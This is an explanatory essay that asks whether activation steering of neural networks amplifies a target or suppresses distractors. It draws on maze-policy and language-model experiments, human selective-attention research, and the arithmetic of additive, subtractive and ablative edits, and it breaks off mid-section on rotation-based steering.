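# Is model steering better understood as amplifying a target or suppressing distractors?

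## What is model steering, and what are the two ways of describing it?

Model steering changes a neural network's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights or the prompt. Researchers have used steering to make language models write about a chosen topic, continue a film review in the opposite mood, produce less toxic text or switch to another language.

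Such an edit can be described as strengthening a signal that the person steering wants, or as weakening whatever was competing with that signal. Psychologists have argued over much the same choice in human attention, where listening to one voice in a crowded room might mean turning that voice up or turning the others down. The two descriptions are easy to confuse because the wanted signal ends up stronger relative to its competitors either way. But they lead to different guesses about when steering will fail, which is the main reason to care which one is better.

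### From text to activations and back

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early steering work, each list has 1,600 numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in this model. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation.

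In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, so in "I love dogs" the activation at "dogs" can include information about "love". A feedforward step then processes each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities add up to one, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall. The model draws the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

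### Steering vectors

Many concepts and behaviours seem to vary along lines, called directions, in the space of possible activations. For example, moving an activation along one direction makes the output more or less loving, depending on which way it moves. A steering vector is a list of numbers that moves an activation along a direction when added to it.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, proposed a cheap way to get one, which they called activation addition. It needs a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

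1. Run the model on "Love" and record the activations entering some chosen layer.
2. Do the same for "Hate", and subtract these activations from the first set.
3. Multiply the difference by a number, the coefficient, which sets the strength.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the scaled difference at the chosen layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The edited activation is h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h is the activation that the user's prompt would normally produce, c is the coefficient, and h₊ and h₋ are the activations from the two contrasting prompts. The unedited GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", but with the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

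Even this simple example fits both descriptions, since "Love" minus "Hate" adds one thing and removes another. In early trials on GPT-2-XL, adding the "Love" activations alone worked poorly, and subtracting the "Hate" activations helped. But subtracting the activations for a blank space also helped, which suggests that the subtraction works partly by cancelling whatever any two prompts have in common, and only partly by suppressing hate.

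Later work mostly uses many pairs of examples instead of one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over many pairs, each with one example that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. This is now the usual method. The vector equals the mean activation with the behaviour minus the mean activation without it (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

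### Two vectors in a maze

The puzzle that best introduces the choice between the two descriptions comes from a maze-solving network. Langosco and colleagues trained small networks to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. For one of these networks, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right during training. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change which of the two it did. The network has 15 convolutional layers (a design for processing images) and is not a transformer. It takes in a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each possible move.

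The researchers made a "cheese vector" by running the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. They took the difference in activations at a layer about halfway through the network, a vector of 32,768 numbers, and subtracted it at every step the mouse took in that maze. This isn't necessarily equivalent to deleting the cheese from the picture, because the vector is computed at the starting square and the mouse then moves.

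They measured the effect at forks where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the cheese route fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the probability of taking the corner route rose substantially. Adding random numbers of similar size only made the mouse's path incoherent, so the effect was not just damage. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, though it should have increased cheese-seeking if the vector represented a general drive toward cheese.

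Alex Turner described a second vector in a 2023 blog post. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse heads for the top-right corner more often when an open path leads all the way there. So Turner copied a maze and opened a path to the extreme top-right corner in the copy, without moving the mouse or the cheese. The "top-right vector" is the activations for the opened maze minus those for the original. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, often in other mazes too. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and at a coefficient of 20 the mouse's moves became incoherent in the maze Turner tried. Subtracting the vector had "basically zero impact".

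| Vector | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese: maze with cheese minus same maze without | Almost no change | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right: maze with a path to the corner minus original maze | Mouse drawn to the corner | Almost no change |

Mini and colleagues also applied both edits in the same run, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and the researchers were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other.

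Suppose the person steering wants the corner to govern the output. The corner is then the target, and the cheese is a distractor, meaning other content that competes with the target. Adding the top-right vector looks like amplification, and subtracting the cheese vector looks like suppression. Both edits make the mouse more likely to take the corner route, so someone who saw only its choice at the fork could not tell which edit had produced it.

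Turner did not know why each vector worked in only one direction ("I wish I knew why", he wrote). But in a related network, trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 6×6 block, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking, although Turner reports this for a single maze. Subtraction worked much the same in both networks. The failure of addition in the first network is therefore probably not due to a general fact about adding vectors.

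Mini and colleagues partly explain the cheese result. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave just as it did with no cheese in the maze, though in a few it did not. If the vector mostly carries the information that there is cheese at a certain spot, subtracting it removes that information, while adding it to a maze where the network already detects the cheese gives the later layers no new information. Another of their experiments fits this reading. They found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like a coarse map of the maze) that track where the cheese is. In one channel, they set a single activation to 5.5, far above the usual value of about 0.6, at a place with no cheese. The mouse often went there, at least when the place was not too far from its usual path to the corner. So strengthening a cheese signal can work if the signal was not already present at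 that spot.

The same reasoning might apply to the top-right vector. Most mazes have no path to the extreme corner, so adding the vector would supply the representation of a path, while subtracting it would remove a representation that wasn't there. This explanation is less secure, because if the layer already had a general pull toward the corner, as the mouse's ordinary behaviour suggests it might, subtraction should have weakened that pull.

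On this explanation, what decides whether an edit works is how much room the activation has to move, and the sign of the edit matters only through that. Language models give some reason to think that the pattern varies with content there too:

- Rimsky and colleagues steered Llama 2 with both positive and negative coefficients, so a vector that works in only one direction is not the rule.
- *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering toward English was easier than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language tested. A result counted as a success only if the output was clearly in the intended language and not too repetitive. The paper treats the asymmetry as specific to English in these models.
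- In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), some weak positive edits to a small Gemma model improved its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Reversing the edits sometimes turned the gain into a loss and sometimes just made it disappear.

None of these experiments were designed to compare amplification with suppression. The preference for English, for instance, could mean that English is easy to amplify or that other languages are easy to suppress.

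### What "steering amplifies" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that the sentence "steering amplifies the target" can make three separate claims.

Calling steering "amplifying a target" can be a claim about arithmetic, that the edit adds a vector for the target and does not subtract or erase one for something else. This is easy to check, but we learn little from it because the label depends on which prompt comes first in the subtraction. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" is the same operation as subtracting "Hate" minus "Love". One could equally describe the successful cheese edit as adding a "no cheese" vector.

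Describing steering as amplification or suppression can be a claim about mechanism, that is, about what the later layers do with the edited activation. An added vector might strengthen the computations that serve the target or shut off computations that serve a rival, and the arithmetic is not enough to tell which. Such claims are hard to settle even in a small network. In the comments on the forum version of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and others, 2023), one reader asked why one of the cheese-tracking channels should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply record where the cheese is. Someone replied that the record is part of the motivation, since any motivation must eventually break down into mechanical steps like this one. If people can agree on what the channel does and still disagree about whether editing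 it changes perception or motivation, then calling the edit amplification is also partly a choice of words.

Finally, it can be a claim that someone who thinks of steering as amplification will better predict when it works, how far it carries over to new situations and how it breaks. This predictive claim is the one to test, because it can be wrong and does not depend on labels. No published study seems to have directly compared the two descriptions on steering vectors, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments that researchers ran for other reasons.

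### The two accounts

On the amplification account, the model already represents the target, but too weakly to govern the output, and steering strengthens that representation. The best early evidence for this comes from Turner and colleagues, who compared the probabilities of about 500,000 tokens of web text with and without a "weddings" vector. The tokens that gained most were mainly wedding words. Fewer tokens became reliably less likely, their probabilities changed by less, and they had no obvious theme. It looks as if the vector raised one topic and slightly lowered everything else. However, the vector was built from "weddings" minus a blank prompt, so it included no particular competing topic to suppress. If this account is right, steering should have the most effect where the target is present but faint and the later layers can still respond to more of it. It should have little effect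 where the target is already at full strength, as the cheese may have been. When a prompt works against the target, a larger coefficient should help until the edit starts to damage the text.

On the suppression account, the model could already produce the wanted behaviour, but other content interferes. Steering weakens that content, either by subtraction or by directional ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. The cheese result fits this account well, because the mouse took the corner route far more often although nobody had added anything about the corner. An additive edit can fit too, if the added vector happens to cancel a competitor. The account implies that steering should have the most effect where a specific competitor is active and the edit covers it, and little effect where there is nothing to remove. It also implies a different kind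 of failure under a hostile prompt. Erasing the right direction should work however strongly the prompt activates it, but the edit should fail if the prompt introduces a competitor along another direction, and strengthening the edit should not help much.

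## What did attention research find out about selecting and ignoring?

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people for about seventy years. For the first few decades, they mostly argued about how far the brain processes what a person ignores. They eventually found ways to distinguish a stronger target from a weaker distractor experimentally, even when the person's behaviour looks the same either way.

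### How far does ignored speech get?

In 1953 Colin Cherry played people two spoken messages at once, one in each ear (dichotic listening), and asked them to repeat one aloud as they heard it (shadowing). People managed this fairly easily but could say almost nothing about the other message. They usually noticed if it changed from a man's voice to a woman's or to a steady tone, but not if it changed from English to German.

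In 1958, Donald Broadbent proposed that the brain registers simple physical features of everything that arrives, such as pitch and direction, and that a filter uses these features to let one stream through to a later stage that works out meaning. The brain needs the filter because the later stage can only handle so much. Some of Broadbent's evidence came from playing people three pairs of digits, one digit of each pair in each ear. They tended to repeat all three digits from one ear and then all three from the other, and did much worse when they had to report the digits pair by pair. This makes sense if the filter selects by ear and takes time to switch. Broadbent's is an early selection theory, because the filter acts before the brain works out meaning.

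Several findings soon caused trouble for it:

- Neville Moray reported in 1959 that about a third of people noticed their own name in the ear they were ignoring.
- Gray and Wedderburn (1960) played "mice, 5, cheese" in one ear and "3, eat, 4" in the other. People often reported "mice eat cheese", so they had grouped the words by meaning and not by ear.
- Anne Treisman (1960) swapped the two messages between the ears partway through. People sometimes followed the story into the wrong ear for a word or two before going back.

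A defender of the filter could reply that people's attention sometimes slips to the other ear, which is hard to rule out for the result with names. Treisman instead revised the theory so that the filter weakens the ignored message without blocking it. In her version, each word the listener knows has a threshold, and a faint signal can trigger a word with a low threshold. A person's own name always has a low threshold, and context temporarily lowers the thresholds of words that are likely to come next. This attenuation theory explains all three findings, but it is harder to refute than Broadbent's because it does not specify in advance how much the filter weakens the ignored message.

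Deutsch and Deutsch (1963) went further and argued that the brain works out the meaning of everything it hears. In their theory, known as late selection, whichever item matters most at that moment then gets control of awareness and action. Treisman and Geffen tested this in 1967 by asking people to shadow one ear and tap whenever they heard a certain word in either. People caught 87% of these words in the shadowed ear and 8% in the other, a larger gap than you would expect if the brain had fully recognised both. Deutsch and Deutsch answered that having to repeat a word makes it more important. Treisman and Riley then told people to stop shadowing as soon as they heard the word, and the gap shrank but did not close.

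Still, people process some of the meaning of speech they ignore. In a 1973 experiment by Donald MacKay, people heard ambiguous sentences about throwing stones at a bank in one ear and repeated them aloud, while the other ear received "river" or "money". The ignored word affected how they understood the sentence, although they could not report having heard it.

Nilli Lavie suggested in 1995 that both sides were right about different situations. According to her load theory, perception has a limited capacity but always uses all of it. A demanding task takes up the whole capacity, so distractors get little processing and selection is early. An easy task leaves spare capacity, which people involuntarily use to process distractors, so selection has to happen late. In Lavie's experiments, people looked for one of two letters while ignoring another letter off to the side. An ignored letter that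 called for the wrong response slowed people down when the target was alone, but had little effect when the target was among several other letters.

Brain imaging gives the theory some support. *Evidence of target enhancement and distractor suppression in early visual areas* (Föcker, Beer and Bavelier, 2023) describes an experiment by Rees and colleagues in which people judged words while ignoring moving dots. A brain area that responds to motion was less active when the word task was hard. Other groups found similar reductions as early as V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

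Load theory probably settles the question only in part, however. It lacks an independent measure of load, so researchers may call a task demanding just because people ignored the distractors. When Tsal and Benoni (2010) added letters to the display without making the search harder, the distractor's effect still disappeared. This suggests that the added letters may compete with the distractor directly instead of using up capacity.

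### Where selection happens and how it works

Broadbent, Deutsch and Deutsch disagreed about where in processing the brain selects. That leaves open how it selects, which could be by enhancing the target or by suppressing the rest. People often run the two questions together because Broadbent's filter happens to be both early and suppressive, but every combination is possible:

| | Enhancing the target | Suppressing the rest |
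|---|---|---|
| Early | The brain's first responses to the chosen ear get stronger | Broadbent's filter blocks the other ear, or Treisman's turns it down |
| Late | The brain recognises every word, then gives extra weight to the one that matters | The brain recognises every word, then inhibits the ones that do not matter |

There is some evidence for late suppression. Steven Tipper found in 1985 that people are slower to name a picture if they have just ignored it. One explanation is that the brain recognised the picture and then inhibited it, but the delay could also come from remembering that the picture was something to ignore.

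If a harder task reduces the response to a distractor, the brain may have suppressed the distractor or had less capacity to spare for it, so we can't infer how selection works from the effects of load either. Föcker and colleagues studied both enhancement and suppression in 32 people. A voice told each person to attend to the left or right, and then a striped patch (the target) appeared on one side and a patch of visual noise on the other. On a quarter of the trials with a target, extra stripes nearby made the task harder. Both the enhancement of targets and the suppression of noise patches were larger on these trials, though one of the conditions in the comparison had only 16 trials per person.

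### Does enhancing one thing automatically suppress the rest?

The two effects might grow together because they are one process. In the biased competition model of Desimone and Duncan, neurons that represent different objects inhibit each other. Attention strengthens the neurons for the target, which then inhibit the neurons for everything else, so no separate process has to identify the distractor or act on it directly.

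Reynolds and Heeger's normalisation model gets a similar result by division. Each neuron's response equals its own input divided by the summed input of a whole pool of neurons, plus a constant. For one target and one distractor, a simple version is

target response = aT / (s + aT + D)

distractor response = D / (s + aT + D)

where T and D are the inputs from the target and the distractor, a is the boost that attention gives the target, and s is the constant. Suppose that T and D are both 10 and s is 1. Without attention (a = 1), both responses are 10/21, or about 0.48. If attention doubles the target's input, the target's response rises to 20/31, or 0.65, and the distractor's falls to 10/31, or 0.32. The distractor has lost a third of its response although its own input has not changed. Transformers also divide by totals, for example when they turn logits into probabilities.

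If this were the whole story, people who are good at enhancing targets should also be good at suppressing distractors. Khodayari, Egeth and Courtney (2026), in *Not simply two sides of the same coin*, tested this in five online experiments. People looked for the odd shape in a ring of shapes and reported whether it contained one dot or two. In some blocks of trials, the target appeared in one place more often than elsewhere, and the researchers measured enhancement by how much faster people were when it appeared there. In other blocks, a distractor with an odd colour had a favourite place, and suppression was the speed-up when the distractor appeared there. (The first experiment measured enhancement differently, with a letter that told people which side to expect the target on.)

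Two measures cannot correlate much if either is mostly noise, so the researchers split each person's trials into random halves 5,000 times and checked how well the halves agreed. The resulting reliability is close to 1 for a very consistent measure and close to 0 for noise.

| Experiment | People | Enhancement | Suppression | Reliability of enhancement | Reliability of suppression | Correlation between them |
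|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 161 ms | 31 ms | 0.85 | −0.29 | Not tested |
| 2 | 28 | 64 ms | 21 ms | 0.85 | −0.07 | Not tested |
| 3 | 27 | 38 ms | 20 ms | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 66 | 36 ms | 11 ms | 0.67 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 199 | 27 ms | −1 ms | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

These figures are for reaction times. In the first two experiments, suppression was too unreliable to make a correlation worth looking for. From the third experiment on, shapes and colours changed at random on every trial, so people could not prepare for a particular shape and had to look for whatever stood out. This made suppression a bit more consistent. In the fourth and fifth experiments, suppression was more reliable when measured by accuracy than by reaction time, but the correlations in accuracy were still only 0.05 and 0.10.

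The method could detect correlations where they existed. If the mere presence of a distractor slowed someone more in one kind of block, it also tended to slow them more in the other, with correlations of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.35 in the last three experiments.

The largest experiment is weaker evidence than its size suggests, though. It found no suppression on average, and suppression had a reliability of only 0.18 even when measured by accuracy. Noise in two measures shrinks any correlation between them. With reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.18, a perfect correlation would show up as about 0.33 (the square root of their product), so the observed 0.10 would fit a true correlation of around 0.3. The fourth experiment is better evidence because both accuracy measures had reliabilities of about 0.45. These results make it unlikely that one shared process explains most of the differences between people,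 but the experiments could easily have missed a modest link.

*How spatial attention alters visual cortical representation during target anticipation* (Tünçok, Carrasco and Winawer, 2025), an imaging study, found a different kind of separation. The researchers scanned eight people as they waited for four faint striped patches to appear around the centre of a screen. A cue told them either to expect a question about one patch or to attend to all four. The cue strongly affected how well people judged the tilt of a patch. This was measured with d′, or sensitivity, the distance between a person's average internal responses to the two directions of tilt, divided by the spread of those responses. Sensitivity was 4.0 when the question was about the patch people expected, 1.6 when they attended to all four, and 0.5 when the question was about a patch they did not expect.

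While people waited, activity rose in the parts of the visual cortex that represent the chosen place and fell in most of the rest, compared with when they attended to all four places. The rise was about the same in each area (0.09 in V1 and 0.10 in a later area called hV4), but the fall grew from 0.04 in V1 to 0.11 in hV4. If a single mechanism produced both, we would expect the rise and the fall to change together from area to area.

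This is suggestive, but the study had only eight participants, and a normalisation model in which each area divides by a different pool might produce the same pattern. Tünçok and colleagues also point out that a lower signal could come from the brain amplifying its own activity less, rather than from neurons inhibiting each other.

They could separate the rise from the fall only because they included the condition where people attended to all four places. Many earlier studies compared attending to a place with attending elsewhere, and any difference could come from enhancement, suppression or both. Comparing a positive steering coefficient with a negative one has the same problem unless the experiment also includes the unsteered model.

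Not every study finds that the two processes are independent. In *Can enhancement and suppression concurrently guide attention?*, Kawashima and Amano (2022) repeated an experiment by Chang and Egeth, who had found that people spot a letter faster in a colour they have been searching for and slower in a colour they have been ignoring. Neither effect appeared on average in the repeat. Across individuals, however, enhancement and suppression were negatively correlated, so people who attended more closely to the target's colour tended to be worse at ignoring the distractor's. Kawashima and Amano concluded that people differ in which of the two they rely on. The negative correlation is hard to reconcile with independence, and harder still to reconcile with models in which enhancing the target is what suppresses the distractor, since those imply a positive correlation.

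It seems most plausible that some suppression is a by-product of enhancement, and that the brain can also suppress a distractor directly when there is a reason to.

### Adding noise to tell the two apart

Lu and Dosher (1998), in *External noise distinguishes attention mechanisms*, introduced a more direct way to identify a mechanism than correlations between people. The experimenter adds random speckle to the picture and tests whether attention helps more or less as the speckle gets heavier.

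To see why this works, take a simplified version of their model:

d′ = bc / √(E² + I²)

Here c is the contrast of the pattern the person is looking for, b is how strongly the visual system responds to that pattern, E is the external noise (the speckle), and I is the internal noise (random variation within the brain). More contrast makes the pattern easier to see, and more noise of either kind makes it harder.

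Suppose that attention turns up everything arriving from one place by a factor g. The speckle comes in with the pattern, so it gets the same boost:

d′ = gbc / √(g²E² + I²) = bc / √(E² + (I/g)²)

Dividing the top and bottom by g gives the second form, which shows that turning up the input is equivalent to reducing the internal noise and has no effect on the external noise. If attention instead tunes the visual system more closely to the pattern, less of the speckle gets in. This multiplies E by a number below 1 and leaves I unchanged.

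Some made-up numbers show how different the two are. Let the internal noise be 1. On a clean display, doubling the gain doubles d′, while shutting out 30% of the speckle does nothing because there is none. If the speckle has a strength of 10, doubling the gain improves d′ by less than half a percent, but shutting out 30% of the speckle improves it by 42%. (The full model also includes a nonlinear response and internal noise that grows with the input, because the simple version usually cannot fit people's performance at several levels of accuracy at once.)

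Both patterns appear in real data. In the 1998 work, people judged patches to the left and right of centre, and attention helped only when there was little or no speckle, as we would expect if attention turns up the input. Two years later, Dosher and Lu's *Noise Exclusion in Spatial Attention* reported the opposite result. They showed four people four striped patches at a time, each with one of four tilts. An arrow pointed to one patch 150 milliseconds before the patches appeared, too little time to move the eyes, and a second marker showed which patch to report. The arrow and the marker indicated the same patch on five trials out of eight. For each of eight levels of speckle, the researchers worked out how much contrast people needed to get the tilt right 62.5% of the time.

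With no speckle, a correct arrow made little or no difference for three of the four people. With the heaviest speckle, it reduced the required contrast by 24.5% on average. According to the fitted model, attention filtered out about 30% to 60% of the speckle's power. For the fourth person, the model also had to include some amplification of the input.

It is not obvious why such similar tasks gave opposite results, but the number of patches seems to matter. *Mechanisms of perceptual attention in precuing of location* (Dosher and Lu, 2000) compared displays with two, four and eight patches and found that shutting out noise was more important when there were more patches.

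These experiments are about speckle that lies on top of the target, and ignoring a separate object might work differently. *Neural Strategies for Selective Attention Distinguish Fast-Action Video Game Players* (Krishnan, Kang and colleagues, 2012) reviews several studies in which suppression seems to help with separate distractors too, mainly when there are many of them. In one, Awh and colleagues found that a cue to the target's location made more difference when people expected a noisy display, but only if the display was noisy. This suggests that people choose whether to suppress.

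Krishnan and colleagues also compared 12 players of shooting games with 12 players of role-playing games, in a task where regions to watch alternated with regions to ignore. The shooting-game players did better, particularly when they had to watch four regions at once. Brain recordings suggested that they relied on suppression, while the role-playing-game players relied on enhancement. The evidence for suppression was that people whose brains responded more strongly to the ignored flicker found more targets. But a stronger response could also mean that they failed to ignore the flicker, so this is weaker evidence than the noise experiments provide.

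### Three predictions for steering

The analogy between attention and steering is loose. A person's brain selects for itself, with a task in mind, and can adjust from moment to moment. Steering comes from outside the model, often applies the same change at every token, and gives the later layers inputs that training did not prepare them for. A steering vector also specifies the change itself, while a cue in an attention experiment only shows people where to look and leaves the brain to work out what to change.

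Adding a vector also differs from turning up the input because it adds a fixed amount of the target whether or not the target is there. This is more like the rise in activity that Tünçok and colleagues saw before anything appeared. Amplification by steering could therefore work better in a noisy context than the equation for gain implies, because it strengthens the target without the noise. But it could also insert the target where it doesn't belong. With those reservations, the attention experiments suggest three things to look for.

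The noise experiments suggest comparing steering on prompts with little competing material and prompts with a lot. As competing material increases, steering that amplifies the target should help less and steering that suppresses distractors should help more, as long as the suppressive edit applies to the competing material.

Whether a distractor is new should also matter. People can enhance a target as soon as a cue shows them where it will be, but they seem to need practice with a particular distractor before they can suppress it. Vatterott and Vecera (2012) found that a distractor in a new colour slowed people down at first and stopped doing so after they had seen it for a while.

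Being told about a distractor does not seem to be enough to suppress it. *Can location cues facilitate attentional suppression?* (Poole, Grange and Milne, 2025) reports three experiments, with 554 people in total, which found no sign that telling people where a misleading letter was about to appear helped them ignore it. The participants did not seem to have learnt what the cue meant, so this result is weaker evidence about suppression than the sample size might suggest. For steering, it again suggests that an edit which suppresses one competitor will not help against another. An edit that amplifies the target should work about as well against a new competitor as against an old one of the same strength, because it does not depend on knowing what the competitor is.

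Finally, the two kinds of steering should have different side effects. Poole and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who had learned to suppress a location became worse at reporting letters that appeared there, and kept suppressing it after distractors no longer appeared there more often. Enhancement impairs performance more broadly. For example, d′ fell from 1.6 to 0.5 at the places where people did not expect a question. So suppressive steering should mostly damage tasks that need the suppressed content, and may do so even when nothing is competing with the target. Amplifying steering should do milder damage across many unrelated tasks, and the target should sometimes appear in answers where it is unwanted. A researcher could check this by testing a steered model separately on tasks that need the suppressed content and on unrelated tasks.

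## What do adding, subtracting and erasing each do to an activation?

To use these predictions, we have to know whether an edit strengthens a target or removes a distractor, and we can't reliably tell which from the operation's name. For example, "subtracting a concept" changes activations that never contained the concept just as much as those that did, even though the name suggests filtering the concept out.

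### One direction and three activations

Let h be an activation and u a vector of length 1 that points along a concept's direction. The component of h along u is their dot product, h·u, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The rest of h is perpendicular to u, and the simplest operations leave it unchanged.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the concept's direction be u = (1, 0), so the first number is the component along u and the second stands for everything else. Suppose text that strongly expresses the concept produces the activation (3, 4), unrelated text produces (0, 4), and text that leans slightly the opposite way produces (−1, 4).

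| Operation | New activation | (3, 4) becomes | (0, 4) becomes | (−1, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3u | h + 3u | (6, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Subtracting 3u | h − 3u | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Directional ablation | h − (h·u)u | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Gated removal | h − max(0, h·u)u | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| Removal towards a reference mean m | h − (h·u)u + (m·u)u | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

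In the last row, m is the average activation for some reference text, and its component along u is 1.

Subtracting 3u removes the concept from (3, 4), leaving (0, 4). But it also turns an activation that started at (0, 4), with none of the concept to remove, into (−3, 4). Later layers might treat the −3 as the opposite of the concept, but if ordinary text never produces such a value, their response is hard to predict.

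Subtraction therefore shifts every activation by the same amount rather than filtering out the concept. It preserves the information about which text expressed the concept, because the components 3, 0 and −1 become 0, −3 and −4, with the same gaps between them. Sensitivity (d′) is also unchanged, since the average activations for text with and without the concept stay equally far apart and the spread stays the same. The same is true of addition. If either operation amplifies or suppresses anything, it does so through how later layers respond to the shifted values. For example, if a later layer responds only to components above 1, subtracting 3u turns it off for all three activations and adding 3u turns it on for all three.

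Ablation removes the information from the activation it edits. All three end up at (0, 4), so later layers can't distinguish them. Later layers can still write the concept back into the residual stream, so one ablation may not be enough. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a version that repeats the edit at every layer. Ablation also moves (−1, 4) to (0, 4), so it adds some of the concept when the text leans the opposite way.

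The closest match to what attention researchers mean by turning up a signal is ablation in reverse, h + k(h·u)u, which isn't in the table. Here k sets the strength. With k = 1, the edit doubles the component along u, so (3, 4) becomes (6, 4) and (0, 4) doesn't change. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) makes this edit by giving ablation a negative strength. Most steering described as amplification is addition, though, which adds the same amount of the target to (0, 4) as to (3, 4).

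### Removing a concept only where it is present

An edit resembles a filter only if its effect depends on the activation. The clearest case is gated removal, which subtracts the component if the component is positive and otherwise does nothing. In the example, it changes only (3, 4). Programmers usually write the gate as ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a vector that can both bring in a concept and suppress it. During training, they add the vector when the model should express the concept and apply gated removal when it should not. After training, they suppress the concept by ordinary subtraction, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) points out. How well the vector suppresses the concept is therefore evidence about subtraction, even though it was trained with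 gated removal.

A toy experiment shows what a gate protects. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to compress a colour into four numbers and then reconstruct it. They arranged the training so that red would lie along the first of the four numbers. Cyan, the opposite of red, ended up depending on the same number. They then tried to remove red in two ways, and measured the squared error in the reconstructed colours:

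| Colour | Error with gated suppression | Error after deleting the whole dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both methods removed red, since a random colour would give an error of about 0.33. Only the gated version preserved cyan. The formula in the main text has no gate, but the fuller one in the appendix does, and it is hard to see how cyan could have survived without it. Deleting the dimension also involves rescaling what is left, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. In a second design, Fraser and Wielopolski trained the network to keep every other colour away from red's dimension. Deleting that dimension then did no harm to cyan. So whether ablation damages the opposite of a concept depends on whether the two share a direction. Language models aren't trained to separate concepts this way,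 so we usually don't know whether a concept and its opposite share one.

A language model with a similar problem is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built it so that part of each token's logit is a sum of contributions from labelled concepts. Each concept has its own direction, and each token in the vocabulary has an alignment with that direction, which is positive for tokens that express the concept and can be negative for others. The obvious way to suppress a concept is to lower every token's logit in proportion to its alignment:

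new logit = old logit − s × alignment

where s is the strength. When Madsen and colleagues did this for a concept they call "academic and commercial publishing", it suppressed words about publishing but promoted unrelated ones such as "problem" and "breakpoints". These tokens have a negative alignment, and subtracting a negative number raises the logit. With s = 1, a token with an alignment of −2 would gain 2 points, which makes it about seven times as likely relative to a token with no alignment. Replacing the alignment with max(0, alignment) solved the problem, because only tokens that express the concept then lose anything.

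This gate depends on the token the model might produce, whereas the gated removal in the table above depends on the activation. A word about publishing loses the same amount whether or not the text so far is about publishing, so the edit is still a shift, but one limited to the relevant words. Madsen and colleagues also combine this edit with an ordinary subtraction from the activations at earlier layers. They illustrate the unwanted promotion with a single concept, so it is unclear how often it causes problems.

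### Why zero is not a neutral value

Ablation and gated removal both assume that a component of zero means "none of the concept". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is usually wrong. Activations tend to lie far from zero in some shared direction, and the typical amount of a behaviour in ordinary text is often more than none. If ordinary text has a component of 1, as in the last row of the table, ablation leaves every activation with less of the concept than ordinary text has.

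They propose measuring from a reference point instead. Let m₊ be the mean activation for text with the behaviour, m₋ the mean for text without it, and v = m₊ − m₋ the steering vector. If u points along v, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·u)u + (m₋·u)u + αv

The first two terms are ablation. The third adds back the average component for text without the behaviour, and the last adds the steering vector scaled by α. Setting α to 0 therefore gives every activation that average component, and setting it to 1 gives the average for text with the behaviour. In ordinary additive steering, a coefficient of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and the final component depends on the original one.

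Additive steering and ablation both use only some of the terms in this formula, so they seem less like opposites than their names suggest. The full formula overwrites differences that might be useful. It also raises any activation that was below the reference level, as it does with (0, 4) in the example.

The location of zero matters even for text unrelated to the concept. Dang and Ngo show that ablation at a model's last layer amounts to adding a fixed set of changes to the logits, scaled by the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. Ablation therefore changes the logits for ordinary text too, unless that text's activations are perpendicular to the direction.

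### Turning an activation without changing its length

Every edit so far can change an activation's length. For instance, ablation shortens (3, 4) from length 5 to length 4. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen suggest rotating activations instead, partly because many models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next step anyway. They choose a plane that contains the concept's direction and one other, and rotate only the part of the activation in that plane.

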